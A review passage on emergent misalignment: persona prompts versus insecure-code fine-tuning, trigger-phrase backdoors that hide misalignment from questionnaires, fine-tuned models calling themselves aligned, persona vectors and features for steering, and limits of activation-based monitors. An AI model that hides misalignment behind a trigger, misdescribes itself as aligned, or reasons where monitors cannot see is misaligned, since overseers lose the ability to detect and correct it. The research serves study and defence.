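A prompt can also make a model malicious. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) compared such prompts with harmful training, using a 30-item questionnaire about five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They told GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 to play eight unpleasant characters, including a vengeful prison guard and a hedge-fund executive who sees compassion as weakness. They also gave the questionnaire to copies of these models that they had fine-tuned on insecure code, without assigning the copies a character.

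Models prompted to play villains scored low on care and fairness. The fine-tuned models still scored high on both, and their scores for other concerns tended to rise. None of the eight characters matched the fine-tuned models' profile. Costa and Vicente conclude that training does more than select a villain the model could already play.

The researchers propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. When GPT-4o answered the questionnaire as 100 varied characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, it chose one end of the scale for 19% of its answers. That share rose to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code, so harmless fine-tuning accounts for part of the change. Across four model families, a measure of how consistently a character repeated its answers fell by 75% after insecure code and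 60% after secure code.

The comparison with villains has two weaknesses. First, a model's high scores on every moral concern may reflect a response bias toward high ratings rather than a moral outlook. Second, the eight villains were all open about their cruelty, whereas a con man would claim to care about others. A prompt for a deceptive character might match the trained models more closely, especially since Weckauff and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code describe themselves as aligned.

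Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared behaviour instead of questionnaire answers. They made four models malicious in one of three ways, then gave them 2,000 prompts from real users. GPT-5.4 rated how evil the answers were from 0 to 100. The researchers also used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each prompt was from the insecure-code examples.

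| Method | Average evil rating | Correlation between distance and evil rating |
|---|---|---|
| A system prompt to be evil | 49.9 | −.08 |
| Eight examples of evil answers in the conversation | 17.5 | .43 |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −.75 |

The system prompt had the largest effect on average. The effect of fine-tuning weakened as prompts became more distant from the training data. The effect of the system prompt showed no consistent pattern of this kind, but the models differed widely. In Olmo, one of the four models, the correlation was −.66 with the evil system prompt and −.65 with fine-tuning.

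If good characters work the same way, developers should test a trained persona on tasks unlike its training examples. A prompted persona might have a broader effect, but only while the model has the prompt in its context and follows it. This extrapolates from villains, though, and a safe persona usually has less to change.

Developers can also use a prompt to create training data. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated answers with a system prompt describing an evil character, then fine-tuned two small models on them. These models became much more misaligned than models fine-tuned on wrong advice, which had almost no effect by the paper's strict measure of intent to harm. Training on the character also left the models' general knowledge nearly unchanged. The researchers also trained models to show the character only when a trigger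 phrase appeared. Without the phrase, these models behaved almost normally, so a questionnaire that didn't include it would probably miss the misalignment.

### Measuring character from internal activity

Researchers can try to measure a model's character without asking it questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one method, *persona vectors*. To get a vector for honesty, researchers prompt a model to behave honestly and then dishonestly, and take the difference between its average internal activity in the two cases. Heidari and colleagues did much the same for evaluation awareness. Researchers can then use the vector to score new responses or steer the model.

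The best evidence that such directions affect behaviour comes from changing the activity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used a different method to break activity down into separate features, and found a "toxic persona" feature that could be used to predict whether a model would become misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) did something similar in four open models. Strengthening single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned their behaviour close to normal.

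But a direction that works for one fault can fail for another. Li, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo on bad medical advice, after which 4.5% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model reduced the figure to 1.3%. Removing the direction from a copy fine-tuned on insecure code instead raised it to 15.3%. Weckauff and colleagues got better transfer with classifiers that detected harmful answers from internal activity, which worked above chance on every other copy of Qwen. But those classifiers read the activity while the model was writing its answer, so they may partly detect harm that is visible in the text itself.

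Failing to extract a vector for a trait doesn't prove that the trait is absent either. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard method could not extract vectors for some traits, but that a vector from a related fine-tuned model could recover a missing direction.

A newer approach translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A better reconstruction requires a more informative description, but the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model did better with the descriptions than without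 them.

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) explains why Anthropic's team now concentrates on such practical uses. Models may do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning, where monitors that only read text could miss it. Anthropic already uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text in its monitoring, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

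Safe persona prompts are a particular problem for persona vectors because researchers often build the vectors from prompts that tell the model to have a trait. A prompt that says "You are honest" may therefore raise the honesty reading even if the model's behaviour doesn't change. A developer could check for this by fine-tuning one copy of a model to report its mistakes and another to hide them, then giving both the same safe persona prompt. If the reading is equally high in both copies, it is measuring the prompt. If it is lower in the copy that hides mistakes, it contains some information about behaviour beyond the prompt.
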